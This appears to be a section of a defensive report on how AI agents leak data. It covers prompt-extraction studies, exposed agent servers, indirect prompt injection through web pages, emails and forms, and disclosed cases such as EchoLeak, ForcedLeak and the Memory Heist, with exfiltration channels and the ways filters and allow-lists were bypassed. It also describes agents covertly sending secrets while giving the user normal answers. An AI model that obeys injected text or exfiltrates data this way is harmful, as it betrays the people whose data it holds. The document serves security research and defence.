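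Shen and colleagues also checked whether GPTs listed their files accurately. When asked for a list, a GPT sometimes left files out or named ones that did not exist, so a convincing answer did not prove a leak. They note that earlier studies did not check this. Su and colleagues, for example, reported a 41.2% success rate in extracting files from 1,000 GPTs by asking for them, but some of those successes may have been made-up answers.

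Makers had some warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported that by 14 November 2023, OpenAI was telling makers that people could download files when Code Interpreter was on. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post about a related flaw that exposed one GPT's files to another, noted that OpenAI had begun turning the tool off by default in new GPTs. Even so, in the July 2024 catalogue data, Code Interpreter was on in 83,208 GPTs with knowledge files, more than half of all the GPTs that had such files.

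Some makers tried to protect their files by instructing their GPTs not to disclose them. Shen and colleagues tested three such instructions in their own GPTs. One prevented downloads when it was the GPT's only instruction, but failed every time the researchers combined it with an ordinary description of the GPT's task. The most effective one explicitly forbade downloading and copying. Three of the four GPTs that used it leaked no files, and the fourth leaked a quarter of its files.

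### Leaks in later studies

Later studies still found that GPTs disclosed their knowledge when asked. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store. Only five used knowledge files, 24 in total, and a plain request for details succeeded on every file. However, 17 of the files belonged to a single GPT, so the 100% success rate mostly reflects that one GPT. Wu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the GPT produced the requested details, which is a looser test than comparing its answers with known file names.

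A larger study, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether public applications would reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions their makers write. It covered 200 applications on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 93.5% revealed their system prompts. About half of the applications that did so had been instructed not to.

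The researchers repeated each question ten times to guard against invented answers. If they could not ask the developer for confirmation, they counted a leak only when at least seven answers agreed and two reviewers accepted the result.

For many applications, the most valuable thing in the hidden instructions was a description of the task. But 4.7% of the leaks exposed material from the application's knowledge, including private documents, and 1.6% exposed secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had put the key for a mapping service in the instructions, so a stranger who extracted them could have used the service at the developer's expense.

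All six platforms acknowledged the findings, and Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program". Unlike Zenity's report to Microsoft, a report of this kind of leak may therefore not lead to a specific fix.

A patient stranger can also rebuild much of an agent's knowledge without making a suspicious request. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by asking questions like those of ordinary users. They automatically picked out names and other details from each answer and used them in later questions, which led the agent towards records it had not yet revealed.

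The researchers tested the method on six collections of 200 records, covering subjects such as health, finance and law. With 200 questions for each collection, they recovered 74.3% of the records on average, or 66.3% when they had no information about the agent's other tools. Demanding everything at once worked much less well. The method also worked on private test agents they built on three commercial platforms (GPTs, Coze and Dify), even though they had told the agents to resist extraction.

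This kind of extraction is hard to distinguish from heavy use. When the researchers put 200 ordinary medical exam questions to the health agent, the answers exposed 41% of its records, while their own method exposed 82%. No single question in either set would look like an attack. A maker who publishes an agent should therefore expect its knowledge to leak gradually, even if all its users are honest.

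The method's coverage fell as Zang and colleagues increased the collection to 700 and then 1,000 records without allowing more questions. The method also cannot reach records that the agent is not permitted to show to that user, but on a public agent every stranger may have the same permissions. The researchers found that 56.2% of the 4,626 tools they surveyed had no permissions of their own, so some of these tools may let anyone who can use the agent search everything behind them.

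None of these later studies repeated the test in which Shen and colleagues copied files to download them. The nearest recent evidence is a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, in which a user reported opening a GPT's complete knowledge file in the iPhone app by tapping its name. The user had tested this only with the account that created the GPT, so the app may have allowed it because the user owned the file. Someone nevertheless replied that everything a custom GPT can access should be treated as public.

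OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* suggests uploading documentation, handbooks or "internal content" as knowledge. This may be reasonable for a GPT that only colleagues can use, but the evidence better supports the forum's advice for a public GPT. These studies did not test the reference files in the plugins that are replacing custom GPTs.

### Agents that organisations host themselves

An organisation that runs agent software on its own servers has to set up the login page and network restrictions itself. If it gets them wrong, a stranger may reach the controls behind the agent without having to persuade the model of anything. In May 2026, Microsoft called this an "exploitable misconfiguration", meaning that software is exposed to the public internet with missing or weak checks on who users are and what they may do. The result can be serious even if the software has no bugs and the attacker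 has little skill.

Microsoft found one such case in Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI systems. Its standard installation on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of servers, was open to the internet and required no login. Anyone who reached its web page could run commands with almost complete control over all the servers in the group. Attackers were already exploiting this. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned on authentication by default.

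Two other products, Microsoft's AutoGen Studio and kagent, which runs agents that manage Kubernetes, were safer at first because their standard installation did not put them on the internet. But neither required a login by default. If an organisation made kagent public, strangers could ask its agents to install malicious programs or reveal the keys to paid AI services. Publicly exposed copies of AutoGen Studio displayed such keys in plain text.

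Strangers can sometimes use an agent's tools directly, without going through the agent. Agents often reach these tools through MCP servers, programs that offer them in the standard format described earlier. Microsoft reports that 15% of the remote MCP servers it observed were "severely insecure" and gave anyone access to sensitive internal data or operations. Some of these were connected to HR systems, support tickets and private code. The servers acted with their own permissions no matter who made the request, the same weakness that maker credentials create in Copilot Studio.

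*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 3,233 of 7,973 live servers (40.55%) requiring no authentication. That count can include harmless servers, such as one that lets anyone check the weather. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found one that exposed real sensitive information. Microsoft's 15% is closer to a measure of harm, but it comes from the company's own security product and may not represent servers elsewhere.

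These counts also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports four scans for MCP servers in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third scan, 193 were missing from the fourth, three days later.

### Exposed copies of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and other services. It became popular in late January 2026. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys published its search, which looked for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages, so others can repeat the count.

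By default, only someone using the same computer can open the control page, so the owners of these copies had probably changed a setting or installed the software on a rented server. Most of the pages in the total still asked for a token, a secret code that works like a password, so strangers could find them but not get past the login.

The number of completely open copies was probably much smaller. HackingPassion reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a researcher at the security company Dvuln, found more than 1,800 control pages in an early search. Eight of them required no authentication, so a stranger could run commands on the owner's computer and read the assistant's settings. OpenClaw also stored the keys to its owner's other accounts in plain text, so an intruder could get into those accounts too. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, includes exposed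 control pages among its OpenClaw cases.

A token offers less protection if the software has a flaw. According to Techzine, the security company SecurityScorecard found exposed control pages at 28,663 internet addresses and judged that 12,812 copies were vulnerable to a complete takeover. One known flaw let an attacker steal the token if the owner clicked a malicious link.

Later counts vary widely. longform.social cites 135,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on 31 March, and attributes the gap to differences in timing and method. The two figures do not show that the number halved. OpenClaw is mainly a personal assistant, so they also do not show how many copies had access to an organisation's data.

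*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 OpenClaw weaknesses that people had described on Reddit and GitHub. Problems with access control made up 35.3% of them, unintended exposure 18.4%, and injection of all kinds 16.7%. These are shares of what people chose to report, so they may not match the weaknesses attackers use most. Still, they suggest that someone securing an OpenClaw installation should check who can reach it before trying to make the model harder to trick.

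## How can outside content take data from an agent that outsiders cannot use?

An outsider can take data from an organisation-only agent by writing something that the agent will read. The agent's software puts the outsider's text into the same prompt as the organisation's private information. If the model follows instructions in that text, the agent may send the information to an address that the outsider controls. The employee using the agent is signed in and allowed to see the information, so neither the access level nor the database's permissions stop the leak.

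### From a harmless question to a leak

The research agent described earlier can read both confidential contracts and the open web. An attacker could obtain the price in one of the contracts as follows:

1. An employee asks whether the notice period in a supplier's contract is normal for the industry.
2. The agent retrieves the contract, searches the web and opens a page about notice periods. An attacker wrote this page and hid a passage in it for AI agents to read.
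3. The software adds the page to the prompt, which now contains the employee's question, the contract and the attacker's passage.
4. The model treats the passage as an instruction. The passage asks for the contract price and gives an address where the agent can supposedly compare it with others.
5. The agent requests that address with the price added to the end, and the attacker's server records the request.
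6. The agent tells the employee that the notice period is normal. The answer is correct, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

The attacker could also hide the passage in a database record or in another program's reply, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may work without any input from the user. For example, an agent that sorts incoming email overnight reads strangers' messages while nobody is watching.

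An employee who opens the attacker's page may not see the hidden passage. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched the web for such passages and found about 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in its code. Some of the others were in tiny type or matched the background colour.

The attack fails if the search does not return the attacker's page, the model does not act on the passage, or the software blocks the address. But a web page costs little to publish, and the same page can reach the agents of many organisations.

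### Why opening a page can send data

An agent has to send a page's address to the site to open the page, so even a tool that only reads the web can send data. If an agent asks an attacker's site for a page called "price-4.2-million", the attacker learns the price whether or not the page exists. Encrypting the connection does not help, because encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers and the attacker is the intended recipient.

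The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes this risk in the web tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude, which could bring in hostile instructions and send data out in the addresses it opened. One address can hold only a small part of a contract, but an agent can open many, and the most valuable fact may be a single number.

### The confused deputy

The research agent in this example is the "confused deputy" that David C warns about, a privileged program that an outsider misuses. The term comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, which could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the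 compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

A common remedy is to limit the deputy to the permissions of the person it is serving, which would keep salaries from the canteen worker in the earlier example. This does not work for the research agent, because the employee who asked about the notice period is allowed to read the contract, so the agent can stay within her permissions and still send the contract price to a stranger.

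### Ways in and ways out

An attacker needs a way to get text into the agent's prompt and a way to get data back. The usual ways in are:

| Way in | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Web page | Publishes a page that the agent is likely to open |
| Link preview | Writes the title and summary that a chat program fetches when someone posts a link |
| Email | Writes to an employee whose mailbox the agent reads |
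| Public form | Types the text into an open field, such as "Comments" |
| Shared document | Hides the text in a file that an employee gives to the agent |
| Reply from another service | Puts the text in the data or error message that a tool returns |

The ways out depend on the agent's tools and on the program that displays its answers:

| Way out | What carries the data | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
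| Page the agent opens | The page's address | The site's owner |
| Image in the agent's answer | The image's address | The owner of the site that hosts the image |
| Email | The message, or the address of an image in it | The recipient, or the image's host |
| Search query | The words of the query | The search company, or another site if the tool also accepts addresses |
| Upload to a permitted service | A file | Whoever owns the account |

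A link preview can also be a way out, since a chat program may automatically open an address that the agent has posted.

Attackers often use images, as Willison notes in his collection of these attacks. The employee's browser requests the image, so this can work even for an agent without web access, such as the HR agent.

Search tools can leak data too. Willison describes Abi Raghuram's 2025 demonstration against an agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When someone asked the agent to summarise the PDF, it read instructions to collect clients' names and revenue, put them into a web address and pass that address to the search tool. The tool accepted full addresses as well as search terms, so the data could reach the attacker's site even if an administrator had allowed only searching and forbidden browsing.

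An attack can make an agent fetch data that was not in its prompt when the attack began. In another demonstration that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a fake programming guide and had Google's coding tool Antigravity read it. The agent then searched for the user's passwords for a cloud service. It could not open the protected file that held them with its normal tool, so it used a system command instead.

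Restricting email to a safe recipient may not be enough either. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. According to Willison, these messages could contain outside images that leaked data when the user opened the message. That data could include download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The links worked without a login, so an attacker who obtained one could download the whole file.

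PromptArmor also found a way to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, even though the agent could contact only approved sites. One approved site was Anthropic's own service for developers. The attack gave the agent the key to an attacker's account on that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account.

### Three disclosed attacks

The next three attacks also got around restrictions on where data could go. They came in through an email, a public form and a web page.

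| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | The Memory Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Claude chat |
| Users | Signed-in employees | Employees of Salesforce's customers | The account's owner |
| Data | Emails and files the employee can open | Details of potential customers | Facts remembered from past chats |
| Way in | Email | Public web form | Web page |
| Way out | Image, through Microsoft Teams | Image, through an expired domain | A series of links |
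| Fix | Change on Microsoft's servers | Corrected list of image sites and a check on outgoing links | Claude no longer follows links found in fetched pages |
| Known victims | None | None reported | None reported |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that the signed-in employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain some of this material by emailing the employee. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the attack in *EchoLeak*, using Aim's published account.

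The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with other material. The model followed instructions in the email to add an image to its answer and put sensitive details in the image's address. The employee's browser sent out those details when it tried to load the image. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click anything, though it still depended on the employee asking a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email.

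Microsoft had three defences that should have interrupted the attack:

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary request to a colleague |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The attack wrote the link in a format that the filter missed |
| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | The image's address led to an approved Teams service, which then fetched the attacker's address |

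The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen a plausible answer and perhaps a broken image.

Aim called the flaw an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use information from inside it. This resembles the confused deputy problem. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so per-user permissions limited how much the attacker could take but did not prevent the theft.

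Microsoft made the fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it, but they do not describe the complete fix. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company may have had records to check, but it is unclear what it examined. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product businesses were using. They do not identify any victims.

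### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with the sales and customer records a business keeps in Salesforce. Many businesses also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms, which let people such as conference visitors leave their details on a website. Each entry becomes a lead, the record of a potential customer. When employees ask an agent about the leads, the agent reads text written by whoever filled in the form.

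The agent-security company Noma Security put instructions in the form's description field, which could hold up to 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then collected other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image it added to its answer.

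Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but it had let the registration of one approved domain expire. Willison explains that Noma registered that domain. The rule still allowed images from it, so Noma received the lead data in its server logs.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and made it public on 25 September. Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and added a check that stops agents from producing links to untrusted ones. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that patches now prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses.

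In August, Salesforce also announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce agents would ask for confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. It presented this as a precaution against prompt injection and did not mention ForcedLeak. The change would probably not have stopped Noma's attack, because displaying an image was not one of the listed actions.

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains only that attackers could have used ForcedLeak, but reports with headlines like this one can give the impression that they did. Noma gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which reflects how much damage it could do, not how much it did. Noma has a commercial interest because it sells protection for agents, but Salesforce's patches are good evidence that the flaw was real.

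### The Memory Heist

Claude can remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. Other people cannot get these facts by asking Claude, because each account has its own memory. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a web page could still obtain them.

Anthropic had designed Claude's web tool to prevent the kind of leak in the contracts example. As Willison explains, the tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's web search had returned it, so Claude could not add a secret to an address and open the result. The software enforced this rule, so instructions on a web page could not override it.

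However, the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. A false notice on the site said that AI assistants had to identify their user before entering, and instructed Claude to find the user's profile by choosing one letter at a time. Each link led to a page with another set of letters. Claude never broke the rule, because Paul's site had supplied every address, but the links it opened spelled out the user's name.

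Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. His site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for people to discover. The method is slow because it copies one character per page request. A 5,000-character contract clause would take about 5,000 requests, but a price or a short password would take only a few.

Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages. The company did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Willison describes a successful test and does not report any use of the method against other people.

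### Attacks in real use

EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and The Memory Heist are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product to prove that it has a flaw. New demonstrations appear often. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days. There is also evidence of attempts by people outside research, mostly hostile instructions on public websites. An attempt becomes a data theft only if an agent reads the instructions, follows them and sends data out. Public evidence that agents have sent data out after such attempts is much weaker.

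Khodayari and Acharya carried out one of the largest searches for prompt injections. They scanned 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 typical phrases, and added results from two services that scan internet servers. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were meant to obtain data. Nine of these targeted an agent's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets.

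More than half of the injections tried to make an agent produce rubbish, such as random numbers. Others promoted products, forbade AI companies to reuse a page or tried to identify automated visitors. Some of those aimed at identifying visitors told agents to contact an outside address. An attacker could steal data through the same kind of request, but these injections apparently used it only to find out whether the visitor was an AI agent.

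In the researchers' own tests, models rarely obeyed the instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. However, the count of 13 attempted thefts may be too low. A search for typical phrases would miss a message like the EchoLeak email, which Aim worded as an ordinary business request. The search also covered only public websites, not private mailboxes, form entries or shared documents.

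Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching the same public archive. In the passage quoted by Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google attributed most of what it found to individual website authors running experiments or pranks. Some pages tried to make agents delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. It found few attempts to steal data, and no sign that attackers were using researchers' more advanced methods on a large scale.

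Google also explains that raw counts of injections can mislead, because many of its early matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections as examples. The search left out social media, where Google knew of other injections and planned a separate study. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published further examples from live websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

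*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. It describes injections on malicious websites that aimed to leak sensitive information, make unauthorised payments or destroy data. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are already using the technique as a weapon, but it describes most earlier real cases as minor or anecdotal. It rates severity by the attacker's intent, so an injection can receive the highest rating even if no agent obeyed it. Its most detailed example is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to fool an AI reviewer, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded. Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect these attacks.

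*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. If they succeed, their victims may not notice, because the employee gets a normal answer and the clearest record of the theft may be on the attacker's server. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that visibly damages something.

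The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a recent attempt by Alibaba Cloud, an established Chinese cloud provider, to collect data through a developer's AI agent. In early December, the developer was using the agent with the company's official command-line tool, and some ordinary requests returned an error message with instructions for the agent. It was to provide the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools. None of this was needed to answer the requests.

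The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the replies came from Alibaba Cloud's own domain, with a valid security certificate. The certificate was good evidence of where the message came from, but not of whether its instructions were safe to follow. An agent allowed to contact only well-known suppliers could have received the same message.

Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the instructions and described them as a defence against suspected automated abuse. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them, although the developer also received them after a single request. The company promised to stop sending such messages as prompts. The developer did not supply the information, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether any other customer's agent sent it data.

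## How often do such attacks succeed, and which defences held in tests?

In tests published in 2026, attacks succeeded in most runs against a small, unprotected model and in about one attempt in a thousand against a recent commercial one. Part of this gap comes from differences between the tests. Some gave the attacker a single attempt and others gave 200, some switched off the protections around the model, and some counted an attack as successful whenever the model followed a hostile instruction, even if no data leaked. In one study, a change of wording raised the same model's leak rate from zero to 100%. The most reliable defences limited where the agent could send data, or kept secrets away from the part of the agent that read outside text.

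### A small agent without protection

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a hostile web page could make an agent contact an attacker's server. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran the whole test on local computers with invented data. Their agent used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The software fetched the page and added its text, title and description to a prompt that already contained a secret.

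The researchers hid instructions in the page's title, description or main text, or in the text of a link. They delivered the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and told the agent to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the hidden instructions were the cause. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user was harmless, so a safety check that read only the agent's answers would have missed them.

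Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, but a short fragment looks less suspicious than a complete password. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the secret whole and in 185 of 240 when told to send it in pieces, probably because the longer instructions gave the model more chances to make a mistake. The first request exposed sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with the whole secret and in 26.3% with pieces.

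That second comparison is uncertain. The paper does not report how often all four pieces arrived, so the attacker may have received only part of the secret in some of these runs. It also gives a lower figure for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

The test made leaking easy because the secret was already in the prompt, the agent had minimal instructions and the software did not clean the page's text. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attacks. The setup raised the success rate and the simple attacks lowered it, so the 88.1% is not a good estimate for commercial products.

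### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini along with four small open models. Each model had to summarise a page while holding a fake secret. Its instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted address and forbade it from revealing the secret to the user. The model's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no data left the computer.

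Every trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. This excludes leaks that would have happened anyway.

The researchers first tried ten types of plainly worded attack, such as direct orders, hidden text and false claims of urgency, and GPT-4o did not leak the secret in any of 200 trials. They then rewrote one type so that the leak looked like routine data handling. Some of the new pages presented the secret as something the task required, and others gave the attacker's server a name similar to the trusted one.

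GPT-4o leaked in all 20 trials with two of the rewritten pages. The table shows the average for each model. The second column covers eight pages, including one with the plain wording for comparison.

| Model | Ten plainly worded types | Routine data handling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
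| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be easier to attack because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. GPT-4o's perfect score against the obvious attacks in the first column is evidence against this, but the second column shows that the score guaranteed little. A company that tested GPT-4o only with obvious attacks would have concluded that it was safe.

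The rule protecting the secret had little effect. GPT-4o leaked it in 31.9% of trials with the rule and 38.1% without it, a smaller difference than between two runs of an identical test (31.9% and 40%). Rahman and Kim conclude that the model followed the attacker's instruction as if it were part of the task, so confidentiality rarely became an issue.

Adapting a working attack page succeeded more often than writing a new one. The researchers wrote 13 new pages, which failed in all 130 trials. They then took a page that already worked and changed only its label for the secret. The agent leaked the secret in 10 of 40 trials with neutral labels, but in none of the 20 trials with labels that identified it as a password or key. An attacker who obtains one working page can therefore adapt it with little effort.

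### The attacker's arithmetic

Rahman and Kim also wrote five versions of one of their strongest attacks and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. The average success rate was 52%, but individual versions ranged from 0% to 100%. They calculated that the chance of at least one version working would rise to 82% if an attacker tried two different versions, and to 96% with three.

The published averages fit success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% for the five versions. With those rates, the calculation is as follows:

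- **One version:** The average is (100 + 100 + 60 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 52%.
- **Two versions:** There are ten possible pairs. Seven contain a version that always works, two combine the 60% version with a useless one, and one contains both useless versions. The average is (7 × 100 + 2 × 60 + 0) ÷ 10 = 82%.
- **Three versions:** There are ten possible sets of three. Nine contain a version that always works, and the other has a 60% chance. The average is (9 × 100 + 60) ÷ 10 = 96%.

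If every attempt had an independent 52% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in two attempts 77% of the time, and in three attempts 89% of the time. The attacker does better here because the set is small. After a useless version fails, two of the remaining four always work.

The 96% figure therefore applies to these five versions of one attack. Five versions of another strong attack succeeded 14% of the time on average. Even so, one failed attack in a test is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can rewrite the page and try again.

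### Defences compared

Both studies repeated their attacks with defences in place. Each row of the table compares the same model under the same kind of attack, without and with the defence. The rates cannot be compared between models because the set-ups differed.

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against obeying web content | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 66.7% |
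| Labels marking web content as untrusted | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| That rule and the labels together | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 56.7% |
| Broad confidentiality rule | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| Separate channel for web content | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| Separate channel and fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Content filter facing unfamiliar encodings | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |
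| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

### Telling or training the model to resist

The simplest defences add a few sentences to the agent's instructions. Lan and colleagues told their agent never to follow instructions from web content, but it still followed them in two-thirds of runs. Putting labels around the web content made no difference by itself.

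Rahman and Kim got a much better result by forbidding GPT-4o to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the secret "in any form". The model then leaked the secret in none of 120 trials. But when they kept a list of forbidden actions and removed the catch-all phrase, it leaked the secret in 39 of 80. An administrator who shortened the rule to make it easier to read could disable the defence without realising it. The result comes from a single model, and they had no new attack that worked well enough to test whether the rule would stop wordings they had not seen.

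Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, takes more resources. SecAlign, a published fine-tuning method, trains a model to ignore instructions in a channel reserved for outside text. Rahman and Kim first used a standard attack to check that it worked in their set-up. The ordinary model followed the attack's instructions in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none.

Against the attacks that looked like routine data handling, however, the SecAlign model leaked in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% without any defence. Each figure comes from a single run, and Rahman and Kim do not claim that SecAlign made things worse. But its success against a standard attack did not carry over to these attacks. SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, not for guarding a secret in an agent with tools.

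### Inspecting the text on its way in or out

A second model can check each page before the agent reads it. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. GPT-4o mini was easy to attack when it did the summarising, so a model may recognise an attack more reliably when that is its only job. But the researchers had told it exactly what to look for, and they regard the 100% detection rate as an upper limit. The EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft classifier built for the same purpose.

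Another defence is to search outgoing requests for the secret. This stops a plain copy, but the model can evade the search by encoding the secret. Rahman and Kim's simplest filter looked for an exact match. Across plain and encoded attacks, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials without the filter and 50% with it.

They then improved the filter so that it decoded every method they had used, and the leaks stopped. But the new version failed in all 20 trials against a simple letter-substitution code that they had left out. Two other unfamiliar codes produced no leaks even without the filter, which is why the table shows an average of 33.3% across the three.

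Lan and colleagues report that no data left in 30 runs with either of two similar filters. One blocked web addresses containing words such as "password", and the other blocked strings of characters that looked random, as passwords often do. Oddly, the agent also tried to send data less often when a filter was in place. It tried in every run without a defence, in 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the randomness filter.

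A filter that checks requests after the model writes them should not change how often the model writes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when the filter was on, but they do not describe how it could have detected the filter. Until someone explains or repeats this result, the successful evasion in Rahman and Kim's test is better evidence about content filters.

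### Limiting destinations or dividing the agent

A destination allow-list lets an agent contact only the addresses on it, so it does not depend on recognising the secret. In Lan and colleagues' test, the attack misled the agent into trying to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt.

Rahman and Kim describe their own 0% as true by construction. They defined an outgoing leak as sending the secret anywhere except the trusted address, and the list blocks exactly that. The result is still useful because it holds for any wording or encoding. However, the list also blocks legitimate requests to other sites. That would hardly matter for an agent that uses two internal services, but it would prevent the research agent from opening most of the web.

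Neither test included an attempt to get around the list of permitted sites. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's address that no sensible list would include, and they warn that a real attacker could take over a permitted site or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere. ForcedLeak worked similarly, through an approved domain whose registration had expired.

The other defence that reached 0% splits the agent into a planner, which decides which tools to use but never sees the web page, and a reader, which summarises the page but never receives the secret. Hostile text can distort the summary, but it cannot reach both the secret and the tool that sends data. Rahman and Kim based this defence on CaMeL, a more elaborate published design.

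The divided agent leaked nothing in 80 trials of the attacks that looked like routine handling. For the plainly worded attacks, the paper reports no leaks in 100 trials in one passage but mentions one leak in another, so the defence may occasionally fail. The agent also summarised nine out of ten clean pages well.

Summarising one page is an easy case because the plan does not depend on what the page says. The research agent often has to read one page before choosing the next, and a planner that cannot see the page would have difficulty doing this. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL reduced performance much more on such tasks. Their agents also each made only one decision, so the study does not cover an agent that tries again after a defence blocks it.

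### From old models to current products

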